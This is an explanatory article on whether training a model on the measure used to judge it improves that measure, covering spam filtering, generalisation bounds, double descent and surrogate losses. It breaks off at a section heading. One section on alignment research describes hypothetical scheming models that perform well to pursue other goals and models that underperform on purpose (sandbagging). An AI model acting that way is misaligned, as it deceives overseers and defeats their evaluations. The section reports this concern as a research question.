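# Whether training on the evaluation objective improves performance on that objective in supervised learning

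## What does it mean to train a model on the measure used to judge it?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer learns a prediction rule from examples labeled with the right answers. Spam filters and handwriting readers are built this way, and so, in part, are today's language models. Developers adjust the rule until its errors on the examples are small, then test it on examples they did not use to adjust it.

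It seems obvious that adjusting a rule to do well by some measure will make it do better by that measure, and a standard definition of learning includes this idea. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, uses the definition from Mitchell (1997), under which a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, according to a performance measure, improves with that experience. The definition establishes what counts as learning but leaves open which training procedures produce it, and on which measures.

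### A filter for spam

An email spam filter is an example of supervised learning. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase*, a public data set from 1999, contains 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers. Of these, 48 are the frequencies of particular words or numbers (such as "free", "credit" and "meeting"), six are the frequencies of characters such as the exclamation mark, and three describe runs of capital letters. The 57 numbers are the input, x, and the label, y, is 1 for spam and 0 for good mail. Since 1,813 of the emails are spam, a filter that let everything through would be wrong 39% of the time. Typical filters built on these data are wrong about 7% of the time.

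A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. One of the simplest multiplies each of the 57 inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total s into a probability of spam, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The 57 weights and the constant are its 58 parameters. If p is above one half, the email goes into the spam folder.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Another is the logarithmic loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. For a spam email, the logarithmic loss is 0.11 if the model gave spam a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if it gave spam a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

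Training usually means gradient descent. The computer works out, for every parameter, how the average loss on the n training examples would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ∂ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)/∂w

Here w stands for the parameters, f for the model they define, ℓ for the loss and η for the step size. The computer repeats the step many times. Stochastic gradient descent, a noisier variant that needs less computation per step, calculates the slope from one randomly chosen example at a time. Both methods need a nonzero slope, but the slope of the error rate is almost always zero because a tiny change to a weight usually changes none of the model's predictions. Developers who care about mistakes therefore commonly train on a different measure, such as the logarithmic loss.

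Before any of this, they set aside some emails, say 1,600 of the 4,601, chosen at random. These form the test set, and the rest form the training set. The filter is judged by its score on the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole field as depending on this "one simple trick". A benchmark is a shared test set with an agreed measure, and according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best earlier score on one. The practice has reached the natural sciences too. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for protein-structure models that had far outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark called CASP.

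### Risk and empirical risk

The test score is an estimate of something nobody can observe. Suppose that emails and their labels come from a fixed source with a probability distribution P. The risk of a model f is its expected loss on one fresh email from that source:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

The trouble, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) puts it, is that learning then means minimising a quantity that we cannot evaluate, because P is unknown. What developers do have is n examples. They put the average loss on those examples, the empirical risk, in the place of the risk:

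R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Choosing the model with the lowest R̂ is called empirical risk minimisation. Its standard justification assumes that the examples are i.i.d., meaning that each is an independent draw from the same distribution P.

The risk and the empirical risk can have their minima at different points. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows this with two curves. The risk is x·cos(πx), and the empirical risk adds a ripple, 0.2·cos(5πx), to imitate the unevenness of a finite sample. The empirical risk has its minimum near x = 1.0, at about −1.2. The risk at that point is −1.0, while its own minimum, roughly −1.05, lies near x = 1.1. Minimising the empirical risk perfectly therefore gives a point slightly off the best one and makes the result look a good deal better than it is.

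A test set fixes the second of these faults. Training chooses parameters that give a low loss on the training emails, so the average loss on those emails understates the risk. The test emails did not influence that choice, so the average loss on them differs from the risk only by sampling error. For a filter with a true error rate of 7% and a test set of 1,600 emails, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points.

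### What "the same objective" can mean

The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the model to lower or raise on the training examples. The evaluation objective is the quantity used to judge the trained model on new examples. People often call the two "the same" when they agree in one respect but differ in another.

Training a model on the measure used to judge it can mean that training and evaluation use the same loss. A filter trained on logarithmic loss but evaluated by the number of mistakes it makes does not meet even this condition.

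Training and evaluation may share a distribution of examples. The good mail in Spambase came from filed work and personal email, so the word "george" and the area code 650 are signs of good mail, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. These signs reflect where the data came from, since George Forman assembled the collection at Hewlett-Packard in June and July 1999, according to Iowa Biostatistics' notes on the data. A filter trained on part of this mail and tested on the rest stays within one distribution. If it were tested on a stranger's mail, the loss function would be the same, but the word "george" would be almost useless.

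The training and test data may also share a labelling process. The spam came from a postmaster and from individuals who had filed messages as spam, and spam can mean anything from chain letters to advertisements. If different people label the training and test emails, a shop's newsletter can be labelled spam in one set and legitimate in the other. The labelling process is technically part of the distribution, since P(x, y) is the probability of the email times the probability of the label given the email. It deserves separate treatment because a developer can easily collect the right kind of emails but label them differently from the test set.

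A random split of one data set, with the same loss for both halves, satisfies all three conditions. Even then, the two objectives are different quantities, because the training objective is an average over particular emails and the evaluation objective concerns emails nobody has seen yet.

### Three claims

The thought that training on a measure is good for that measure contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

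- The improvement claim: training on the evaluation objective raises the model's score on it.
- The best-choice claim: no other training objective would raise that score more.
- The purpose claim: a higher score means that the model does, or aims at, what the objective was written to capture.

In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) describe a fundamental assumption of the field that is closely related to the improvement claim. Developers train on a substitute loss and expect every reduction in it to improve the measure they care about. The paper reports that this often fails in industry. For example, a system that ranks products can get better at ordering the long tail of items while the top few results, which customers look at, get worse.

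Someone can accept the improvement claim but reject the best-choice claim, because a different loss may lead to a better score by giving gradient descent more useful gradients or making better use of the same number of examples. Even a person who accepts both claims can reject the purpose claim, because a filter can reach the best available score by looking for the word "george", which isn't part of what anyone means by recognising spam.

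Spambase also provides a more ordinary example of the purpose claim failing. Its documentation calls marking good mail as spam very undesirable. A filter required to avoid this error entirely on the dataset lets through 20 to 25% of the spam. That is about 360 to 450 emails, or an overall error rate of 8 to 10%, compared with the typical 7%. Most people who depend on their email would still choose this filter despite its higher error rate.

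### Where the error comes from

How far a trained model falls short of the ideal is its excess risk. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split this shortfall into three parts, and the split is useful because each part responds to a different remedy. It compares four models:

- f₀, the best predictor of any kind;
- f₁, the best one within the family that the developers have chosen, such as the 58-parameter formula;
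- f₂, the member of that family with the lowest loss on the training examples;
- f₃, the model that the computer actually returns when training stops.

The excess risk of f₃ is then

R(f₃) − R(f₀) = [R(f₁) − R(f₀)] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)]

with each term averaged over the random choice of training set. The terms are the approximation error (the limit of the model family), the estimation error (the price of having finite data) and the optimisation error (the price of minimising imperfectly). To take invented figures, and error rate as the only loss: if f₀ errs on 3% of emails, f₁ on 5%, f₂ on 6.5% and f₃ on 7%, the excess of four points consists of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The floor of 3% remains because some good and bad emails have the same 57 numbers, and no rule can tell them apart.

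A larger family of models lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but take more computing time. Minimising the training loss further may not lower the optimisation error. f₂ has the lowest loss on the training examples but not necessarily on fresh ones, so stopping early can produce a model f₃ with a lower risk than f₂, which makes the optimisation error negative.

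Bottou and Bousquet compared algorithms for training under a time limit, using models that are linear in their parameters and convex losses, which have no false minima for gradient descent to get stuck in. Ordinary gradient descent minimises the training loss to high precision much faster than stochastic gradient descent does. But the time it needs to bring the excess risk within ε of the lowest the model family allows grows, ignoring logarithmic factors, somewhere between 1/ε and 1/ε², depending on the problem. For stochastic gradient descent, that time grows as 1/ε. The algorithms that were worst at minimising the training loss were therefore the best at learning, because more precision on the training set does not help once the sampling error is larger than the remaining gap to the minimum training loss.

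The same three sources of error organise the theory of neural networks. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give a bound in place of the identity:

expected excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2 · E[sup |R(f) − R̂(f)|] + expected optimisation error

The supremum is the largest difference between risk and empirical risk for any model in the family. It counts twice because a sample can make the returned model look too good and a better one look too bad. Optimisation error here is the remaining gap in training loss, which is never negative. Many analyses set it to zero by assuming perfect minimisation. The review also covers proofs that bound all three errors together for a specified training algorithm, but these concern networks with a special parallel structure.

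So far one loss and one distribution have served for both training and judging. Let training use loss ℓ on distribution P, and let the evaluation use loss m on distribution Q. Write X(ℓ, P) for the expected excess risk of the returned model under the training conditions, which is the three-part sum above, and likewise for other pairs. Then

X(m, Q) = X(ℓ, P) + [X(m, P) − X(ℓ, P)] + [X(m, Q) − X(m, P)]

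The first bracket is the gap from a change of loss, and the second is the gap from a change of distribution, including any change in who does the labelling. In the invented example, both losses were the error rate, so the first gap is zero. Suppose that on a stranger's mail the best possible filter errs on 4% of emails and the trained one on 15%. The excess is now 11 percentage points, of which 4 come from training and 7 from the change of distribution. Nothing in the training data limits those 7 points. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that if the two distributions may differ in any way, every label could be the reverse of what it was in training, and the change would not be detectable from the inputs.

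The equation only splits the error into terms, but it shows that the best-choice claim depends on all of them. Training on m removes the mismatch between the loss and the measure, but the other terms may be larger than they would have been with ℓ. A substitute loss that adds one point of error through mismatch and removes two through easier optimisation gives the better score on m.

The purpose claim does not appear in the equation, because every term on the left-hand side is in units of m, on examples from Q. If m penalizes a blocked letter from a hospital and a missed advertisement equally, the excess risk can fall to zero and the owner may still switch off the filter.

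### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, relies on the improvement claim in both training and testing. Developers rely on it in training when they choose a measure of good behaviour and train on it, and in testing when they use training to bring out abilities that a model might otherwise hold back. In *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls it "a big hope" that training will raise performance in such cases. The speaker recalls that clever prompts gave inconsistent results with GPT-3, an early language model, and that training it to follow instructions worked much better. Joe Carlsmith states the hope more precisely in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*. He proposes that, with rare exceptions, if a model short of wildly superhuman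 ability can do a task and people can check whether it has, existing training techniques can get it to do the task. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Evan Hubinger discusses a test in which developers fine-tune a model on a random part of a question set and score it on the rest, which is the case closest to a random split of Spambase.

The improvement claim also supports one of the field's main worries, which is scheming, the hypothetical case of a model that behaves well in order to pursue other goals later. *Misalignment and strategic underperformance*, a 2025 post that also appeared on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, says the usual concern is that such a model would perform as well as an aligned one. It says a core part of the argument is that training makes models do well by their developers' measurements. People who reason this way distrust the purpose claim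 because they accept the improvement claim. If training reliably produces good scores, developers cannot use a good score to tell an aligned model from a scheming one.

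## When does a lower training loss mean a better score on new data?

In the case most favourable to the improvement claim, developers train and judge a model by the same loss, on examples from the same distribution. Even then, the model can overfit by fitting chance patterns in the training examples, so that its training loss falls while its expected loss on new data rises. How much harm this can do depends mainly on how many models the developers choose from and how many examples they have for choosing among them.

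### A guarantee for a finite set of models

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) derive a limit on the harm for a finite set H of candidate models and any loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate.

Start with a single model f that the developers fixed before looking at the training data. Its losses on n i.i.d. examples are n independent draws of a random number whose mean is the risk R(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such draws is likely to stray from the mean:

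P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the training error of this one model is within 0.014 of its risk with 95% probability.

Developers do not fix the model in advance, though. They take the one with the lowest training loss, and that choice depends on every training example. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, points out that the chosen model's losses on those examples are therefore not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. The way round this is to require that all the candidates have a training loss close to their risk. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Hence

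P( some f in H has |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2|H| · exp(−2nε²)

where |H| is the number of candidates. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n )

It remains to compare the chosen model, f̂, with the best model in the set, f*. If every candidate's training loss is within ε of its risk, then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε

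The middle inequality holds because f̂ has the lowest training loss of all. The margin is therefore 2ε.

Suppose there are a million candidates and 10,000 examples, and the developers want 95% confidence. Then ln(2,000,000/0.05) is about 17.5, and ε = √(17.5/20,000), or 0.030. Every candidate's training error is within 0.030 of its risk, and the chosen model's risk is within 0.059 of the lowest in the set of candidates. Going from one candidate to a million only roughly doubles ε, from 0.014 to 0.030, because ε depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. Halving ε takes four times as many examples.

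The candidates have to be restricted in some way. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also prove a "no free lunch" theorem for any learning algorithm whose training set is smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For each such algorithm, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no mistakes, yet the algorithm has at least a one in seven chance of returning a model that is wrong at least one time in eight.

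### Better than the best, or better than before?

The guarantee compares the trained model with the best one in the set, but improvement is measured against the model before training. The guarantee therefore implies improvement only when the starting model's error rate exceeds the best model's by more than the margin. Suppose the best candidate errs on 5% of emails. With 95% confidence, training on the 10,000 examples will return a model that errs on at most 10.9%. If the developers started with a filter that errs on 30%, training will have improved it, at that confidence level. If they started with one that errs on 8%, it could get almost three points worse and still satisfy the guarantee.

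Nobody knows the risk of the best candidate, but developers can use the same inequalities to check whether training reduced the risk. If the starting model is in the set and the training loss falls by more than 2ε, the risk must have fallen too, because each model's training loss is within ε of its risk. In the example, a six-point drop in training error is enough to establish an improvement on new data, but a one-point drop is not.

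This matters most for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on examples of one task. The model may be good at the task from the start, and the examples may be few. With a million candidates and 100 examples, the margin 2ε is 0.59, which is too wide to be useful for an error rate. The danger would remain even with a tighter bound, as an invented example shows. Suppose the starting model errs 5% of the time, the only alternative errs 8% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the developers have 20 examples. Training can then only keep the starting model or replace it with a worse one. The worse model has a 23% chance of making fewer mistakes on the 20 examples, in which case empirical risk minimisation switches to it. With a hundred such alternatives, the chance of a switch rises to 64%, because at least one of them will almost certainly make no mistakes, and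 the starting model has a 64% chance of making at least one.

Developers guard against this by fine-tuning in small steps and stopping early. That keeps the model near its starting point, which in effect shrinks the set of models that training can produce.

### Large neural networks

For a large neural network, a guarantee based on counting candidates requires an impractical number of examples. Sutherland considers a 100-megabyte network, which is small by today's standards. It occupies 800 million bits, so it has up to 2 to the power of 800 million possible versions, a number whose natural logarithm is about 554 million. To guarantee with only 50% confidence that the trained network is within 20 percentage points of the best one, developers would need about 28 billion examples. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes used in many of the relevant experiments, has 50,000 training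 images.

Theorists had subtler measures of a model family's size than a count. One of them, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit labels assigned by coin toss. If a family cannot fit random labels, a good fit to real ones is evidence of a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether standard networks could fit random labels. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 and then, with the same settings, on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. The results below are for training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

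| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

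The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. They could also memorise the labels when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels.

A bound that depends only on the family of networks and the training procedure must hold for both halves of the table. It must therefore allow for a gap of 90 points between training and test accuracy, so it cannot explain why the gap for Inception with true labels was only 14. The usual safeguards against overfitting do not explain it either, since weight decay and cropping raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels by only about three points, to 89.05%. Inception's training accuracy was perfect with both true and random labels, so a developer could not have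 used training performance alone to tell the useful network from the worthless one.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as the central puzzle about generalisation: the set of models is not simple, yet the trained model does well on new data. One answer that theorists now offer is to measure the simplicity of the model that training returns instead of the size of the set it came from. The idea needs only a small change to the union bound. Instead of allotting every candidate an equal share of the failure probability δ, give more to the models with short descriptions, under a code fixed before training. For a model with a description K bits long, the guarantee becomes

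R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a margin of 0.083. A network that needs all of its 800 million bits has a margin of 74, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1. This approach also distinguishes the two halves of Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the margin more than 1 and so guarantees nothing, while a network that has learned a real pattern may have a far shorter description. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to probability distributions over models. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), they can account for cases in which a larger network does better than a smaller one with a similar training loss, because the larger one can be more compressible.

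These bounds still don't let developers predict, before training, that a given run will help. Once they have trained a network, a fresh test set tells them more about its error rate than any of these bounds. By Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed model, they can measure that rate to within 0.014 with 10,000 test images, whatever the size of the network, as long as they haven't used those images to choose between models.

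### Training for too long

Early stopping is a common remedy for overfitting. Developers hold back some examples as a validation set, check the loss on it during training and keep the model version with the lowest validation loss. But the best time to stop depends on which loss they measure.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and tracked its log loss and error rate on test images. Both fell sharply after 250 passes through the data, when the researchers cut the step size to a tenth. From then on, the log loss rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

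Error rate and log loss can move in opposite directions because only log loss depends on how confident the model is. As *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) explains, the error rate on the training images is zero once the network gives every correct class the highest probability. The log loss keeps falling until each of those probabilities is 1, so training keeps making the network more confident. On new images, some of that confidence is misplaced. Suppose a model choosing between two classes is wrong on 29% of cases and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8. Its average log loss is 0.71 × 0.22 + 0.29 × 1.61, or 0.63. If further training lowers the error rate to 27% but raises the confidence to 0.99, the log loss doubles to 0.73 × 0.01 + 0.27 × 4.61, or 1.25.

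In this experiment, the measure that Guo and colleagues trained on was the one that got worse. Stopping early would have given better probabilities but raised the error rate by two percentage points. Temperature scaling can also improve the probabilities, with little computation. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out examples, before converting them to probabilities. This lowers the network's confidence without changing any of its answers, and Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

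### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, falling while they are too simple and rising once they are flexible enough to overfit. Around 2018 and 2019, researchers drew attention to a second fall beyond the U, a pattern they named double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues documented it in a wide range of networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). In one experiment, they gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, then trained image networks of increasing width for 4,000 passes through the data. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak where the networks were only just large enough to fit the whole training set, and then fell again.

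Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak informally. A network that can barely fit the data has, in effect, only one way to do so, and forcing it to fit the wrong labels as well ruins the pattern it had learned. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one that fits the wrong labels while leaving the rest of the pattern intact.

Longer training also lets a network fit more examples, so the same peak in test error can appear within a single training run. With 20% of the labels wrong, a large network's test error fell, rose and fell again. A medium-sized network's test error fell and then rose, without falling again, so stopping early was the right choice.

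Adding training examples can also hurt performance on new data, because it increases the size of the smallest network that can fit the training data. In one setting, training on four times as many images did not improve networks in a certain range of sizes. Some German-to-English translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. The translation result is more relevant to whether training on the evaluation objective improves performance on it, because those models were evaluated on a version of the log loss they were trained on.

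None of this requires a neural network. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines the effect in least-squares regression, where the learner fits one weight to each of d input variables, and where theory gives the curve exactly. Let the inputs be independent standard normal variables, let the true weights have squared length 1 and let the labels contain noise with variance σ². When several sets of weights fit perfectly, the learner takes the smallest. Its expected excess risk is

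(1 − n/d) + σ² · n/(d − n − 1) for n < d − 1

σ² · d/(n − d − 1) for n > d + 1

With 100 variables and σ² = 0.25, the excess risk more than triples, from 0.76 after 50 examples to 2.6 after 90, then falls to 0.25 after 200.

Later work has made double descent look less important in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues found no case where extra data hurt when they stopped training at the best moment, although in one case test error still peaked at an intermediate model size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the effect is no longer expected with early stopping, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces the effect to about three decades before its rediscovery. A developer is most likely to see it when training a model to completion on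 noisy labels that it can only just fit.

### When more data makes the average worse

Adding a training example can raise a model's average risk even when examples already far outnumber parameters, a case that double descent does not settle. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) proved this in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, even for models with one parameter and the same loss in training and evaluation. They call a learner monotone if one more training example never raises its risk, averaged over all possible training sets.

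One of their examples can be worked by hand. The model predicts y = h·x, where the slope h is the only adjustable parameter, and the loss is the squared error. Almost all data points have x = 0.1 and y = 1, which a slope of 10 fits exactly. The rest, one in 100,000, have x = 1 and y = 1, which needs a slope of 1. No slope fits both, so the model is misspecified.

If all n training examples are of the common kind, the learner picks h = 10. It then makes no error on common examples and a squared error of (10 − 1)² = 81 on rare ones. If one of the n is rare, least squares gives

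h = (1 + 0.1(n − 1)) / (1 + 0.01(n − 1))

and the squared error on a common example becomes 0.81 / (1 + 0.01(n − 1))². Write q for the probability of a rare example. Since q is tiny, training sets with two or more rare examples hardly matter, and for moderate n the average risk is close to

q · [ 81 + 0.81 · n / (1 + 0.01(n − 1))² ]

This rises from about 0.00082 for one training example to 0.00088 for ten and 0.00101 for 99, an increase of 24%, and then falls. A larger training set is more likely to contain a rare example, which affects the fitted slope as much as 100 common ones because its input is ten times as large and least squares weights inputs by their square. Adding common examples reduces that effect, but until there are about 100 of them, the growing chance of including a rare example matters more.

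The theorem applies more generally to linear models without a constant term, trained and judged on the squared loss, the absolute loss or the hinge loss (a common choice for classification). For any sample size n, Loog and colleagues can construct a distribution on which adding one more example makes the average result worse. Regularisation does not reliably prevent this. In one of their examples, adding a small penalty on large weights turned a learner that improved steadily with more data into one that did not.

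The counterexamples are consistent with the guarantee for finite sets and others like it, which give upper bounds on the risk. These bounds fall as n grows, but the risk can rise for a while below them. The counterexamples rely on distributions chosen for the purpose, and in the one above the increase in risk is tiny in absolute terms. They show that more training data on the same objective doesn't always help on average, but they give no reason to expect harm in an ordinary project. Some learners provably never get worse on average as n grows. For example, when the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, the excess risk shrinks exactly in proportion to 1/n.

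### Learners that never get worse

The natural fix is to keep the old model unless the new one does better on held-out examples. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) developed procedures of this kind, and the best of them made the wrong decision less than 1% of the time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But a comparison on a finite sample is sometimes wrong. If the new model is worse, any procedure that might adopt it does worse on average than keeping the old model, though a procedure that always keeps the old model can't improve.

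Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) proved in *Monotone Learning* that any learning algorithm for classification can be converted into one whose expected error rate never rises with more data, whatever the distribution. Their method deliberately makes the model slightly worse by replacing some of its answers with random ones, and it reduces this noise as the data grow. The gain from reducing the noise offsets the loss when the method occasionally switches to a worse model. With two classes, noise would help a model that is wrong more than half the time, so the method first compares the model with its exact opposite and keeps whichever does better on the sample.

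The conversion causes a moderate loss of accuracy. With m examples, the converted learner does about as well as the original does with some number between m/30 and m, apart from an extra error that shrinks roughly as √(log m / m). The result settled a 1996 conjecture by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi that no learner could be monotone and also approach the best possible error rate on every distribution. Pestov had already refuted the conjecture for two classes in 2021 with a specially built algorithm. The theorem covers only the error rate, so it does not apply to the squared-loss example of Loog and colleagues. It also concerns the average over training sets, so a single unlucky sample can still produce a worse model.

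### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text, and fine-tuning then teaches it, for example, to follow instructions. Most developers have assumed that a better pretrained model gives a better fine-tuned one. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took publicly released versions of the model, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data with the step size that worked best for it.

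Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily as it was pretrained on more text. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance matched that of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and do not know whether it would appear there with more pretraining.

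To look for the cause, they pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more a given amount of noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size had the same effect. At first the gains from longer pretraining outweighed the added damage, but eventually the damage exceeded the gains. A smaller step size reduced the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task. On two of the classification tasks, the score on the fine-tuning task itself eventually fell as pretraining got longer, even with the best step size.

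Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to developers' usual practice of reducing the step size towards the end of pretraining. This lets the model settle in a sharper part of the loss surface, where the loss climbs steeply when fine-tuning moves the weights. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each with a range of step sizes and compared them at equal training loss. The models fine-tuned with larger steps had drifted further from the pretrained model and lost more of its general abilities. The step-size explanation may not be complete, since Springer and colleagues reduced the step size to zero in all their small pretraining runs and still found the longer ones more fragile. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low step sizes.

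The model kept improving on the pretraining objective as pretraining continued, which is consistent with the claim that training on an objective improves performance on it. But in OLMo-1B, the later checkpoint was a worse starting point for training on something else.

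## If the measure cannot be trained on directly, does a substitute loss reach it?

The guarantees for a finite set of models assume that a computer can find the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. It usually can't when the loss is the error rate. Gradient descent fails because the slope is almost always zero. Other search methods are limited too, because the problem is NP-hard in general even for linear classifiers such as the 58-parameter spam filter, as Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) point out in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*. This means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Developers instead train on a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise, and hope that the error rate falls with it.

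### Three substitutes for the error rate

Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for good mail, and let s be the filter's score, where a positive score means spam. The margin, t = y·s, is positive when the filter is right and negative when it is wrong. The most common surrogates are functions of this margin.

| Loss | Formula | t = 2 | t = 0.5 | t = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 if t ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
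| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
| Squared | (1 − t)² | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The logistic loss is the spam filter's logarithmic loss, written in terms of the margin. All three surrogates are convex, which makes them easier to minimise. They also depend on how far a score is from zero, while the error rate does not. The squared loss penalises margins above 1, so some developers set it to zero there. The results below hold for either version.

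### When a surrogate leads to the lowest error rate

Take all the emails that look the same to the filter, and let η be the fraction of them that are spam. The filter gives them all one score s, and its average surrogate loss on them is

η · φ(s) + (1 − η) · φ(−s)

where φ is the surrogate. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a surrogate classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, a score that is zero or has the wrong sign always costs more than the best score. A convex surrogate is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined slope at t = 0 and that slope is negative. The three surrogates in the table all qualify. A loss equal to e⁻²ᵗ for negative margins and e⁻ᵗ for positive ones does not, because it has a kink at zero. For any η between 1/3 and 2/3, its best score is exactly zero, which doesn't say whether the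 email is spam.

For every calibrated surrogate, Bartlett and colleagues prove that there is a function ψ such that

ψ( R(f) − R\* ) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ\*

Here R is the error rate, Rφ is the risk under the surrogate, and the stars mark the lowest values any predictor can reach. Since ψ is zero only at zero, the excess error must go to zero whenever the excess surrogate risk does. Theorists call this property Bayes consistency.

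For a convex calibrated surrogate, ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2), where H(η) is the lowest average loss any score gives on emails with spam fraction η. With the squared loss, the best score is s = 2η − 1, so H(η) = 4η(1 − η) and ψ(θ) = θ². With the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ.

Suppose training brings the squared loss to within 0.01 of its lowest possible value. The square of the excess error is then at most 0.01, so the filter's error rate is at most 10 percentage points above the best possible. No smaller limit holds in general. If all emails look the same and 55% are spam, a filter with a score just below zero lets everything through and is wrong on 55% of emails, while blocking everything would be wrong on 45%. The filter's squared loss is almost exactly 1, and the minimum is 4 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.99.

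An excess hinge loss of 0.01 allows at most one percentage point of excess error. But getting within 0.01 of the minimum may be harder for one surrogate than for another, so this bound alone doesn't make the hinge loss the better choice. Bartlett and colleagues also show that the bound for losses such as the squared loss improves when few cases have nearly even chances of either label. Suppose at least 75% of the emails in every group of lookalikes have the same label. Each wrong decision then adds |2η − 1|, which is at least 0.5, to the excess error and at least the square of that amount to the excess squared loss. The excess error is therefore at most twice the excess squared loss, so an excess squared loss of 0.01 allows at most two percentage points of excess error.

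The theorem counts against the best-choice claim. With enough data and a rich enough family of models, training on a calibrated surrogate leads to an error rate that no other training objective could beat. The theorem guarantees less about improvement before that point. If the excess squared loss falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the upper bound on the excess error falls from 14 percentage points to 10, but the excess error itself could rise from 3 points to 8.

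### When the model family is too small

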